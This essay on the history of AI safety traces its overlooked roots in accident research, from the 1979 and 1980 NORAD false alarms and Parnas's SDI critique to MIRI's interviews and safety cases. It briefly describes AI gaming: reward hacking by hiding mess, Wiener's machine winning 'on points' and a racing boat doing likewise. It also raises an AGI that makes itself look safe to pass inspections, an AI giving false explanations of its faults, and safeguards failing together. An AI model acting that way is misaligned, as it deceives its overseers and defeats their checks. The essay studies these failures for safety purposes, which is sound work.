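On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a large Soviet attack. The data came from a simulation used to test the warning system. Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, writes that an operator mistakenly connected the computer running the test to the live system. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified documents, treats the cause as less certain, because NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, and the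 plane from which the president would have commanded a nuclear war took off without him. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the mistake was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

The alarm of 3 June 1980 began at the headquarters of the American bomber force in Nebraska, where screens showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more. The screens cleared, then showed missiles launched from the Soviet Union. After that, the Pentagon's screens showed an attack from submarines. About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The duty officers doubted the warning because NORAD saw no attack and the other displays contradicted each other. They cancelled the alert after 3 minutes and 12 seconds. The same fault caused another false alarm three days later.

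Investigators blamed a 46-cent chip in a computer that passed warnings from NORAD to other command posts. To test the lines, the computer constantly sent messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, other digits replaced some of the zeros. The designers had not used any of the standard methods for detecting garbled messages.

During one of these alarms, an aide called Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, in the middle of the night to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from calling Carter when the aide called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) puts them in June 1980.

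Borning thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles, because people had time to notice the mistake and the procedures required a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, also relied on what he called "human safeguards", though he warned the president to expect more false alerts. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied the incidents as normal accidents, was less reassured because a Soviet missile test at the wrong moment, or a political crisis, might have led officers to do something worse.

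No machine in these incidents counts as AI. The 1979 computers displayed a simulation that people had prepared, and the 1980 computer sent wrong numbers. The alarms therefore fit only the stakes reading.

### Parnas on missile defence

It is harder to decide whether AI was involved in the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. President Reagan announced it in 1983. Its software would have had to track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and aim the weapons. The computer scientist David Parnas had worked on military software for years and did not object to defence research in general. In June 1985 he resigned from the project's computing panel and submitted eight short essays explaining why nobody would be able to trust the system.

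Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, begins by contrasting software with most older machinery. In an amplifier or an engine, a small change in input usually produces a small change in output, so engineers can test it at some settings and infer how it will behave in between. A program moves between separate states, and a tiny change in input can put it in a very different one. Large programs have far too many states to test. In practice, programmers make software reliable by letting people use it and then fixing what goes wrong. The US Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and soldiers in Vietnam left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers.

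Missile defence would have allowed none of this. Nobody could test the whole system realistically without a nuclear war, and the war would be over too quickly for anyone to correct the program. The enemy could also change its missiles and decoys on the day of the attack. Mathematical proof could not solve these problems either. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of fewer than 500 lines, while a study for the Pentagon expected the defence software to need 6 to 10 million. A proof also requires a correct description of what the program should do, and nobody knew enough about the attack to write one.

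One of the eight essays is about AI, which some people hoped would solve these problems. Parnas says the term can mean either using computers for problems that only human intelligence could solve before, or a particular technique in which programmers ask experts for their rules of thumb and write those into a program. He thought the technique was dangerous because experts' rules turn out to be incomplete and inconsistent, so programmers keep adding more until nobody can predict what the program will do. Some of the tasks also had no experts to ask, since nobody could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

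John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who had named artificial intelligence, took the other side. McCarthy (1985) wrote that opponents of missile defence had "no basis in computer science for predicting its failure", and argued that a simulated battle could be more complex and more stressful than a real attack. This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody could test the system under heavy load, but a weaker one to Parnas's worry about surprises, because a simulation contains only what its designers thought of.

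Parnas therefore did write about AI in a system whose failure could be catastrophic, although only one of the essays was about AI and the danger came from the program's unreliability. In that essay, Parnas also observed that people stop calling a program AI once they understand how it works, as they had stopped thinking of arithmetic as a sign of intelligence. Under the intelligence reading, writing about real machines can therefore drop out of AI's history as the machines become familiar. This won't happen to the computer in *Colossus*, which is fictional and has no actual workings for people to understand.

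### Borning on intentions

Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, asked more generally how far anyone should depend on computers in nuclear forces. He defined reliability broadly, to include whether a system does what people intended, or what they should have intended if they had known more. In October 1960, for example, NORAD's warning system reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. A radar in Greenland had detected the rising moon, which nobody had considered when specifying the system's behaviour. Borning pointed out that proving the program matched its specification would not have helped, because the specification didn't account for the moon either.

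Borning worried most about proposals to launch missiles as soon as the sensors reported an attack. The physicist Richard Garwin had calculated that even if the missiles received a thousand stray signals a minute, accidental firing would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it very misleading, because it covered only the chance that random noise would imitate the launch code, and Garwin's plan would no longer have required a second kind of sensor to confirm the attack. AECL's figure of 1 in 100 billion for the Therac-25 had the same fault, since it was precise but covered only one small part of the danger.

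Borning applied Perrow's theory to nuclear command in a footnote. He also treated the American and Soviet forces as one tightly coupled system, because an alert on one side could set off an alert on the other. Unrelated events could also combine. On one night during the Suez crisis of 1956, American commanders heard of unidentified jets over Turkey, which were swans; a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, which were escorting Syria's president; a British bomber shot down, which had in fact broken down; and a Russian fleet on the move, which was on a planned exercise. An American general reportedly feared that they might trigger NATO's plan for an all-out nuclear attack.

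Borning discussed AI more briefly. The Pentagon had begun a five-year, $600 million programme meant to produce, among other things, a battle management system that would suggest what to do and send out orders. Borning expected the system to give useful answers only in situations that its experts had foreseen. He warned that AI might one day lead to computers largely controlling battles, including nuclear ones. Some engineers still object on these grounds. The Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* proposes keeping "unassurable technologies like AI" out of nuclear command altogether.

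The comparison with *Colossus* makes the timeline's selection harder to defend. In both the novel and Borning's article, governments hand military decisions to computers because of an arms race. The novel's computer is dangerous because it is so capable, whereas Borning describes the danger of one that is not capable enough, a flaw nobody can discover before a war. None of the timeline's thirteen entries describes a catastrophe caused by an incompetent machine, so Borning's article arguably contained a significant new idea about AI as a catastrophic risk. A compiler could reasonably answer that AI takes up only a small part of the article.

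That answer would not work for everything written at the time. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects pieces from 1985 to 1987 that opposed military AI directly, including an *Atlantic* article that explained AI and software reliability to general readers.

### Wiener's borderline essay

A quarter of a century earlier, Wiener (1960) had brought together the speed of automation and the danger of a badly stated purpose in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He attacked the common belief that people can always control a machine because it contains only what they put into it. Programs that played draughts could already beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning. He argued that an off switch is no use to someone who does not know when to press it, and a fast machine may finish its task long before anybody understands what it is doing.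 Wiener compared its operator to a patient whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand because the limbs send back no information about their position.

This part of the essay could serve as the opening of a textbook on automation accidents. Its argument does not require a machine more intelligent than people, and Wiener said explicitly that machines could outperform people at a task without exceeding their intelligence.

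Wiener then imagined a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Humanity would probably be gone before the machine had enough real wars to learn from, so its programmers would have to train it on war games. If the rules for winning did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the nation's survival. OpenAI's racing boat behaved in this way 56 years later. Wiener also thought that more capable machines brought Butler's catastrophe closer, since nobody can have a slave who is both completely intelligent and completely obedient.

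Wiener's essay meets the rule for inclusion on all three readings, but it is a borderline case because a historian of accidents could include it just as easily. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible, whose owner goes bankrupt because nobody stops it in time and nobody wants the bottles. Wang, writing for Tech Policy Press, placed Wiener in the tradition of existential risk, but the passages on operators who cannot keep up fit conventional safety science at least as well.

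### AI that does smaller harm

Two other works concern machines that are clearly AI but harm few people. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to keep machines from causing harm while carrying out orders. In one of their examples, a robot told to fill a pothole fills it but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy road. In another, a program told to free up disk space deletes irreplaceable files.

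Weld and Etzioni's remedy was a rule they called "dont-disturb". The rule protects a condition, such as "this file is on backup tape or still exists". A plan obeys it if every file that met the condition at the start still meets it after each step. A program that needs disk space therefore can't delete a file with no backup unless it copies the file to tape first. If it can't do that or free the space another way, it must disobey the order. A weaker rule, "restore", requires the program to tidy up afterwards, but direct orders override it. The method assumed that the program knew everything relevant and that nothing else changed the world while it worked, which they acknowledged was a serious limitation.

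Weld and Etzioni studied goals that leave out something people care about, a problem close to the centre of alignment. Their work also links directly to safety engineering, because they cite a 1986 paper by Leveson and ask, without answering, how the safety of such agents relates to software safety in general. Oren Etzioni was later one of the sceptics in Khatchadourian's profile of Bostrom.

John Fox and Subrata Das wrote *Safe and Sound* (2000) about AI that helps doctors make decisions and manage treatment. In its description of the book, the publisher says that small errors in medicine "can spell human catastrophe", meaning a catastrophe for a patient. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems* (2001), Fox explained that the book combined AI with software engineering methods and discussed the technology's risks as well as its benefits.

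Fox listed some of those risks years later in a MIRI interview, *John Fox on AI safety*. Programmers might make mistakes, the system's medical knowledge might be wrong, or doctors who relied on it might lose their skills, which was Bainbridge's concern about operators. None of these involves a machine that pursues the wrong goal. Fox thought that standard safety engineering could probably handle simple household and hospital robots, but he saw no convincing reason to believe that existing techniques could guarantee the safety of a medical superintelligence.

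### The works classified

The table applies the three readings to these works, together with Perrow's *Normal Accidents*. Muehlhauser's entries stop at 1993.

| Work | Catastrophic stakes | Intelligent machine | Harm from pursuing a goal | In Muehlhauser's timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Yes | Yes, in the future | No | Entry |
| *Colossus*, 1966 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Entry |
| Minsky, 1984 | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | Further reading only |
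| Wiener, 1960 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Absent |
| Perrow, 1984 | Yes, though mostly short of global disaster | No | No | Absent |
| Parnas, 1985 | Yes | In part | No | Absent |
| Borning, 1987 | Yes | In part | No | Absent |
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | No | Yes | Yes | Absent, after the last entry |
| Fox and Das, 2000 | No, one patient at a time | Yes | Mostly no | Absent, after the last entry |

The stakes reading explains why the timeline leaves out the pothole robot and the medical systems, but it would include Parnas and Borning, and perhaps Perrow. The intelligence reading excludes Perrow and the false alarms, but it would include Weld and Etzioni, the medical book, and the parts of Parnas and Borning that deal with AI. The goal reading is closest to the argument that alignment is a different problem, and it excludes nearly all the accident research. But it would also exclude Butler, the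 timeline's starting point. None of the three readings explains why Wiener is missing.

The 1993 end date doesn't fully explain the omissions. It rules out separate entries for the works of 1994 and 2000, but Muehlhauser's lists of further reading include papers by Yudkowsky from 2001 and 2011. Weld and Etzioni would have fitted well beside Minsky, under the story of the robots who obey their orders too thoroughly.

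A rule about machine takeover fits Muehlhauser's choices better than any of these. Nearly all the entries are about machines that overtake people or take power from them, and six of the thirteen headings contain the word "superintelligence" or its plural. The rule would admit Butler because it doesn't require the machines to have a goal. It would exclude Perrow, Parnas, Borning, the pothole robot and the medical systems, in which people keep control or lose it to a machine that has no goal. It is also a reasonable way to understand "AI as a potential catastrophic risk" for someone who ran the Singularity Institute. But the rule is inferred from the finished list, so it describes what Muehlhauser did and cannot show what he had in mind. It would also still admit Wiener, who named Butler when he wrote about the same catastrophe.

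### Innocent causes

Muehlhauser wanted new ideas, which could explain some of the gaps. *With Folded Hands* had covered badly stated purposes in 1947, so a compiler might have thought Wiener added little. However, no earlier entry includes Wiener's war game or his operator who cannot tell when to intervene. Wiener also discussed the danger of fast machines 33 years before Vinge's argument about confinement, which has an entry. The novelty requirement did not apply to the lists of further reading, since they consist largely of works that repeat or develop an idea.

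Lack of time is a more plausible explanation, since Muehlhauser left most of the work to assistants. He also called the timeline "incomplete" in its opening paragraph, so readers can't fairly treat an omission as a judgement against the omitted text.

An incomplete list is a more plausible explanation for one missing article than for a whole missing literature. If a compiler had an independent 50% chance of finding each of ten qualifying articles, the chance of missing all ten would be 1 in 1,024. The chance is higher in practice because people find old works by following references, so they tend to find or miss a literature as a whole. Parnas's essays and Borning's article appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading magazine for computer scientists, but a compiler who started from Good and Vinge could still have missed them.

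Wiener's case also suggests that compilers left out earlier work because they were unfamiliar with it rather than because they were concerned about status. He was famous, so a community looking for distinguished predecessors had good reason to claim him. The LessWrong post *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, which Rice's timeline credits to Jonah Sinick, appeared the year after Muehlhauser's timeline. Rice then gave Wiener's essay an entry, as one would expect if earlier compilers had not read it. Burden and colleagues left Wiener out again in 2023, although neither the post nor Russell's work on him was new by then.

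## Whether AI safety writers knew and used the accident literature

In January 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were "no existing major works to cite" on his topic. Muehlhauser quotes this in his 2012 narrative, just after listing 34 works that Yudkowsky could have cited in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). Yudkowsky was nearly right if his topic was only how to give good goals to a machine that improves itself, but he had missed a good deal of work on how to keep intelligent machines from doing harm, including some by people who knew the accident researchers.

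*Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, another of Muehlhauser's posts, names some of the usual precursors among the earlier writings that Yudkowsky cited, including Williamson's robot story, Good's 1965 article and Vinge's 1993 essay. Its list of works he did not cite includes three more pieces by Good, Cade's 1966 book, books by Moravec and Kurzweil, two standard AI textbooks and some early work on machine ethics. The list has nothing by Bainbridge, Perrow, Leveson or Neumann.

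A few of the 34 works deal with safety in working systems. Weld and Etzioni, who wrote about the robot and the pothole, cite Leveson. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), published in a magazine for computer professionals, Clarke considered what the laws implied for information technology. Blay Whitby warned in 1996 that neural networks raise worse safety problems than older AI programs, because people can test them but usually cannot find out exactly how they work. "Gordon (2000)" is probably a paper that MIRI later listed under the surname Spears, on checking that a software agent still obeys its rules after learning something new.

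The item closest to accident research appears only as "Harper (2000)". It is almost certainly a paper by Chris Harper, then a robotics doctoral student at the University of the West of England, replying to a group of safety engineers that included Leveson.

### What safety engineers thought of AI in 2000

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000. About two months later, members of a University of York mailing list on safety-critical systems began arguing about AI. Ken Frith, who advised companies on safety, had clients who wanted to put neural networks and other AI into equipment that could hurt people. He usually told them they shouldn't, but they were getting harder to refuse. He asked how anyone could provide "satisfactory assurance" for a system that keeps changing itself as it learns.

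Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, passed on the engineers' advice for anyone who had to deal with such a request immediately. They should first try to redesign the system without the AI. If the customer insisted on the AI, they should surround it with conventional interlocks, chosen after an ordinary hazard analysis. If that was impossible, they should withdraw from the project. Peter Ladkin, another member of the list, pointed out that engineers had a professional duty to say when something was beyond the state of the art. If they all did so, the customer would find nobody to approve the system.

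Harper also tried to explain why formal methods, the engineers' best tools, did not help. Like Borning, he pointed out that a proof takes the required behaviour as given, so it cannot show that this behaviour is safe in the real world. He thought researchers first needed a science that could explain and predict intelligent behaviour, and that the safety community had put this subject aside while it worked on programming errors. In 2015, Soares made a similar case for theory before engineering, though he was thinking of far more capable machines.

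One of Harper's examples was a Lufthansa Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Air traffic control had given the pilots wrong information about the wind, so they landed too fast, and the wings were still producing lift after the wheels touched the ground. The braking system was designed not to engage until sensors showed that the aircraft's weight had settled evenly on its wheels, and by then too little runway was left. Harper thought the delay was correct, because braking on unevenly loaded wheels could have swung the aircraft off the side of the runway. On this view, there are limits to how safe a designer can make a machine whose safety depends on its surroundings.

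Muehlhauser's narrative therefore cites at least one work that leads directly to Leveson and her colleagues, but only as a name and a date in a long parenthesis, and nothing in the narrative suggests that Muehlhauser had followed it up. Someone preparing a post for MIRI's blog later came across the York debate through Harper's paper and shared it online as an interesting find.

The field's two best-known authors, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, did not draw on the accident literature either. Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter takes the story of Fermi's reactor from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and cites nothing by Perrow, Leveson or Bainbridge. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* does discuss an automation accident, the 2010 flash crash, in a box separate from its history of AI. Bostrom concludes from the crash that simple programs can interact in complicated and unexpected ways, and that risk can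 build up in a system without anyone noticing. This is very close to Perrow's theory, but Bostrom does not mention Perrow there.

### MIRI consults the engineers

Muehlhauser began to use the literature on dangerous computers in August 2013, seventeen months after his timeline. In MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), he described what he took to be a common view among specialists, that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, but people have more ways to check it if they can also see how it works. However, many of the most useful AI methods, such as neural networks, are among the hardest to inspect.

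Most of the people he quoted worked on AI in hazardous settings. One of them, the medical AI researcher John Fox, had written in 1993 that every safety method, from hazard analysis to rigorous testing, relies on the design team to predict the circumstances in which people will use the system. Fox argued that no one can do this because there are too many possible interactions. Perrow had based his theory of accidents on much the same observation.

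A footnote to the post describes how the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, partly because the display of its Aegis missile system was unclear. Muehlhauser took the case from Neumann and referred readers to Neumann's long list of computer-related disasters. So at least one historian of AI safety clearly knew by then that people had been collecting such accidents.

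Muehlhauser also thanked several people for comments, including Fox, Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. They may have skipped the footnote or seen a draft without it. Still, it is hard to argue that the people around MIRI had no access to accident research after 2013. *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, a shorter notice on LessWrong, invited readers to discuss which parts of the common view were wrong or "don't apply well to AGI".

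Over the next year MIRI interviewed specialists about systems that must not fail. Muehlhauser usually asked the questions. The table lists six of the interviewees and shows how MIRI used their work in an August 2014 post about the groundwork for safe artificial general intelligence.

| Interviewee | Subject | Use in the August 2014 post |
|---|---|---|
| Gerwin Klein | Mathematical proof that the core of an operating system is correct | Quoted on why systems that are easy to think about are easier to verify |
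| Roger Schell | Long-term research on computer security | Used as evidence that people can prepare for a threat decades ahead |
| Kathleen Fisher | HACMS, a US defence programme to build secure machines from scratch | Programme named as an approach to extend |
| Greg Morrisett | SAFE, a similar programme for computers | Programme named as an approach to extend |
| Emil Vassev | Formal verification | None |
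| Johann Schumann | Checking air traffic control and other critical software at NASA | None |

The six were mostly experts in proving software correct or keeping intruders out of it. Schumann came closest to accident research, as his work included statistical analysis of incidents involving unmanned aircraft, according to MIRI's *Johann Schumann on high-assurance systems* (2014). None of the six was a sociologist or specialised in how operators behave. MIRI had gone to the most mathematical part of safety engineering, which suited its hope of proving theorems about AI.

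Muehlhauser's questions show that he saw these engineers as allies. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification* (2014), he described two "cultures" among the AI scientists he had met. People in the first would build a system that works and try to make it safe near the end, while those in the second thought strong guarantees were possible only if designers planned for safety from the start. He placed most machine-learning researchers in the first, and Fisher and others who worked on safety-critical systems in the second.

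Muehlhauser also considered how to adapt their methods. Klein's team had proved the correctness of a microkernel, the small program at the centre of an operating system, while the other software that ran on top of it could be unproved. In a conversation with Steinhardt that MIRI (2014) transcribed, Muehlhauser imagined an AI built the same way, with a small core that was rigorously proved correct and vision and movement that could use any method that worked. He thought some such guarantee would be necessary because nobody could keep testing a self-improving machine, switching it off and adjusting it. Steinhardt thought it more promising to solve easier problems first.

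### What MIRI did with the answers

In an August post, MIRI (2014) uses the interviews to argue that work on AGI could start early. One precedent is research on covert channels, which let a program leak information by a route nobody intended for communication, such as the timing of its actions. Researchers had studied these channels decades before anyone saw one in use, and Schell had described a few other successes of early research. The post also draws on a US Air Force project whose engineers had concluded that nobody could fully test autonomous aircraft, and on the computer scientist John Rushby's work on safety cases.

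MIRI then divided the available research into methods for checking that a complex system matches its specification and research that would help people work out what the specification should be. Klein, Fisher and Morrisett worked mainly on checking. MIRI chose to concentrate on specifications "rather than building on current formal verification methods", partly because few others were working on them and partly because better theory would help MIRI set priorities.

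The post also warns that engineers who think only about ordinary software failures could miss some dangers, such as an AGI that makes itself look safe because passing inspections serves its goals.

MIRI therefore knew of one branch of safety engineering, consulted it and chose not to build on it. This was a decision about what to research. In the post, MIRI credits the engineers generously and does not discuss who should count as a predecessor. Leveson, who blamed most software accidents on flawed requirements, might have approved of MIRI's choice. But MIRI looked for requirements in mathematical models of an ideal reasoner, where she would have studied a plant, its operators and its managers.

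Fox told MIRI how companies treat safety. In the early 1990s he had started a project called Rigorously Engineered Decisions, to design AI that people could trust with medical choices. He had assumed that AI companies would accept a duty of care, as drug companies do when they test a medicine before selling it, but he later called this naive. Companies that sold tools based on AI research focused on winning customers, and safety "always takes a back seat". Proving that a product is safe costs money and may reveal that it does not work very well. Fox concluded that AI would probably need to be regulated like medicines.

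Accident researchers had been offering this kind of explanation since Three Mile Island, and MIRI published it on its website. The August 2014 post has nothing comparable about companies or regulators. Fox, a specialist in hazardous AI, also thought that people who worried about superintelligence had much to teach medical researchers, who might offer their practical experience in return.

### Accidents as a research agenda

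*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* made accidents the field's explicit subject in 2016. Steinhardt and Christiano, who had both commented on Muehlhauser's post about transparency, wrote it with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, John Schulman and Dan Mané. The paper defined an accident as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design" of a real AI system, and explained five research problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

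The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, which is a harmful side effect. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might hack the reward by covering the mess up. Its owners cannot check every object it throws away, so they need a way to oversee it with only occasional checks. While it is still learning, it might try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Habits that are safe in the office it was trained for might be dangerous in a factory.

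In a passage on related work, the six authors praised earlier engineers who had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but observed that such work had seldom dealt with modern machine learning, where formal verification is often not feasible. That is a good reason to set the work aside, and it is close to Frith's worry of 2000, but it applies only to mathematical proof. Bainbridge's argument about people who supervise machines does not depend on how the machine was programmed, and it applies directly to the owners who can check only some of the robot's work.

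Six years later, AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) included *Concrete Problems*, alongside discussions by Yudkowsky and others at MIRI, even though the paper's main example is an office-cleaning robot. People in the field could evidently accept writing about ordinary accidents as their own when its authors were already part of the community.

### Perrow and Leveson reach the field

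In 2021 Robert Williams and Roman Yampolskiy applied Perrow's theory of normal accidents to AI at length in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had long written about how to confine a superintelligence, and Muehlhauser's 2013 post listed two of his works on safety engineering for AI. The paper combines Perrow's theory with its main rival, high reliability theory, which researchers developed to explain why certain organisations run dangerous technology for long periods with hardly any serious accidents. Such organisations train constantly, keep backups, and let the people closest to a problem make decisions, while a strong common culture keeps everyone working towards the same ends.

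High reliability theory seems to conflict with Perrow's theory, which held that some systems must eventually have accidents. Williams and Yampolskiy adopt a solution from earlier researchers, in which high reliability theory describes an organisation in the years before an emergency and Perrow's theory describes the emergency itself. An organisation may begin with careful procedures that everyone follows, but its staff then find shortcuts, as Rasmussen described, and different groups drift away from the written rules in different ways. This does little harm until an emergency requires the groups to work closely together and they find that they no longer know what the others will do.

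Their paper also contains an early technical example of automation becoming riskier as it became more sophisticated. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers built adaptive controllers, which estimate how a machine behaves by measuring its responses. If the machine ran smoothly for a long time, the controller received too little information and its estimates slowly drifted, until it began to swing the machine back and forth. The swings gave the controller enough information to correct its estimates, and the machine ran smoothly again. Engineers called this "bursting". It would have baffled an operator who had worked only with simpler controllers, and designers could not predict it before connecting the controller to a real plant.

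Williams and Yampolskiy contribute to research on transparency by applying Perrow's warning about safeguards to the popular AI safety remedy of making systems explain themselves. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges disagreed, which further confused the operators. An AI that gives a plausible but false explanation of its own malfunction could also confuse its operators, and might be harder to repair than one that only reports that it has failed.

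They still treat the two bodies of work as separate, defining AI safety as a field concerned with the long-term risks of AGI and presenting it as something to combine with accident theory. They use Perrow's work but don't treat him as a predecessor of AI safety. Their evidence about current systems might have led them to a broader definition. Of 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures, they judged that only eight involved malicious intent, and that the AI itself could be described as malicious in only two of those. One of the two was a video-game opponent that exploited a bug.

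*AI Accidents* (2021), written for policymakers by Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner of Georgetown University, sorts failures into three types and illustrates them with invented disasters. In a failure of robustness, the system malfunctions in unfamiliar conditions. For example, driverless taxis that brake for human faces stop short near buses carrying a singer's portrait, and thousands of cars collide. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something slightly different from what people wanted. A chip factory sets its software to minimise unplanned stoppages on the packaging line, and the software destroys the expensive machines that make the chips. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

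Arnold and Toner write that robustness is the same basic concept that reliability engineers have long applied to nuclear and chemical plants, although AI brings new difficulties. They also expect accidents to be more likely when competitors are in a hurry and when systems are complex and work fast. The second point resembles Perrow's argument. Their first recommendation is that companies and governments share information about accidents and near misses. Aviation has done this for decades, and Neumann's RISKS Digest had offered a modest version for computers since 1985.

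By 2024 students could find the older literature in a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024). Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, included a chapter on safety engineering. He calls it useful to consider AI safety "within the broader context of safety engineering", and draws lessons from aircraft and nuclear power plants. The recommended reading includes Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, Perrow's *Normal Accidents* and two books by Nassim Taleb about rare and extreme events.

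An accident at OpenAI shows why students of AI might need such a chapter. Researchers were training a language model to write pleasant text when someone tidying the code reversed the sign of its reward, so the model was rewarded for whatever people liked least. It trained overnight without anyone stopping it, and by morning it was producing sexually explicit text. The mistake was trivial, and an automatic check that halted training when the text got worse would have prevented the result without any advance in alignment theory. Interlocks on the Therac-20 prevented overdoses in a similar way.

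Hendrycks goes further than Williams and Yampolskiy by using safety engineering as the framework for understanding AI safety. This is a claim about how the two subjects are related now, and it leaves open whether AI safety grew out of the older discipline. A student could accept the whole chapter and still trace the field's origins to Good and Yudkowsky.

### Safety cases and layers of protection

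Companies and governments have borrowed procedures as well as ideas. MIRI cited Rushby on safety cases in 2014. In 2024 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger precautions as its models become more dangerous, and said its new assessments drew on the safety cases used in other high-risk industries. Hendrycks put that policy on the same reading list as Perrow and Leveson.

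David Krueger, who wrote the account of how the field's names changed, helped adapt the method to AI. In 2024 he and three co-authors described how a developer could build a safety case for an advanced AI system. The developer might argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, or that outside controls would stop it. For a more capable system, the developer might have to argue that it would behave well even if it could do otherwise. Nuclear engineers can make versions of the first two arguments, since a reactor may be too small to melt down or may have a containment building, but they have no equivalent of the third because a reactor doesn't choose how it behaves.

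The *International AI Safety Report* has brought some of these methods to governments. Its first full edition, in January 2025, described techniques from safety-critical industries that AI developers could adopt, though Dobbe complained that it still confused safety with reliability. The second edition, published in February 2026, emphasises defence in depth, an approach long familiar in nuclear safety. Developers use several safeguards because any one may fail. They might train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its output and watch for suspicious users.

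Defence in depth protects less when safeguards fail together, as redundant parts do when their shared power supply fails. If three safeguards each stop 90 per cent of harmful requests, 1 request in 1,000 gets past all three when they fail independently, but 1 in 10 does when every request that gets past one also gets past the others. This problem is likely to be serious for AI, because a filter may be a language model with much the same weaknesses as the model it checks.

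### Whether the histories caught up

AI safety researchers have used more and more of the older literature since 2013, but the field's histories have hardly changed. The *Timeline of AI safety* on Rice's website still describes the years from 1950 to 2000 as a time of scientific speculation and fiction, and the next twelve years as the time when organisations with close connections to transhumanism were founded. Burden and colleagues published their history two years after Williams and Yampolskiy applied Perrow's theory to AI, but they still built their account of the 2000s around Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Muehlhauser toned down the praise in his narrative, but he added nothing from the literature he had been reading for MIRI.

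Ignorance of the accident literature is a good explanation for the earliest omissions. Yudkowsky said in 2006 that he knew of no major works, and Muehlhauser compiled his timeline before he had shown any sign of knowing Neumann's catalogue. Ignorance also fits the order in which AI safety writers borrowed from earlier work. MIRI first found specialists in mathematical proof, because their interests were closest to its own, and Perrow and Leveson became prominent only later.

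The evidence for deliberate exclusion is much weaker. Showing it would require a historian who knew the older work, used it elsewhere and still left it out. Muehlhauser wrote his histories before he used the older work, and his failure to update an old blog post is little evidence that he chose to exclude it. Krueger comes closer. He had co-written a paper on safety cases before he published his account of the field's names, and that account treats assurance as a neglected problem without mentioning the engineers who had worked on it for decades. But the account begins around 2015 and is about the meaning of words, so he had an ordinary reason to leave them out.

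Ignorance explains the more recent omissions less well. Rice added Wiener's 1960 essay to the timeline after a LessWrong reader pointed it out. The timeline still omits Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, although AI safety researchers have cited it and it was in a textbook by 2024. One likely reason is Rice's rule for the years before 2000, which allows Wiener's speculation about learning machines but excludes Perrow's book, however many people in the field now read it.
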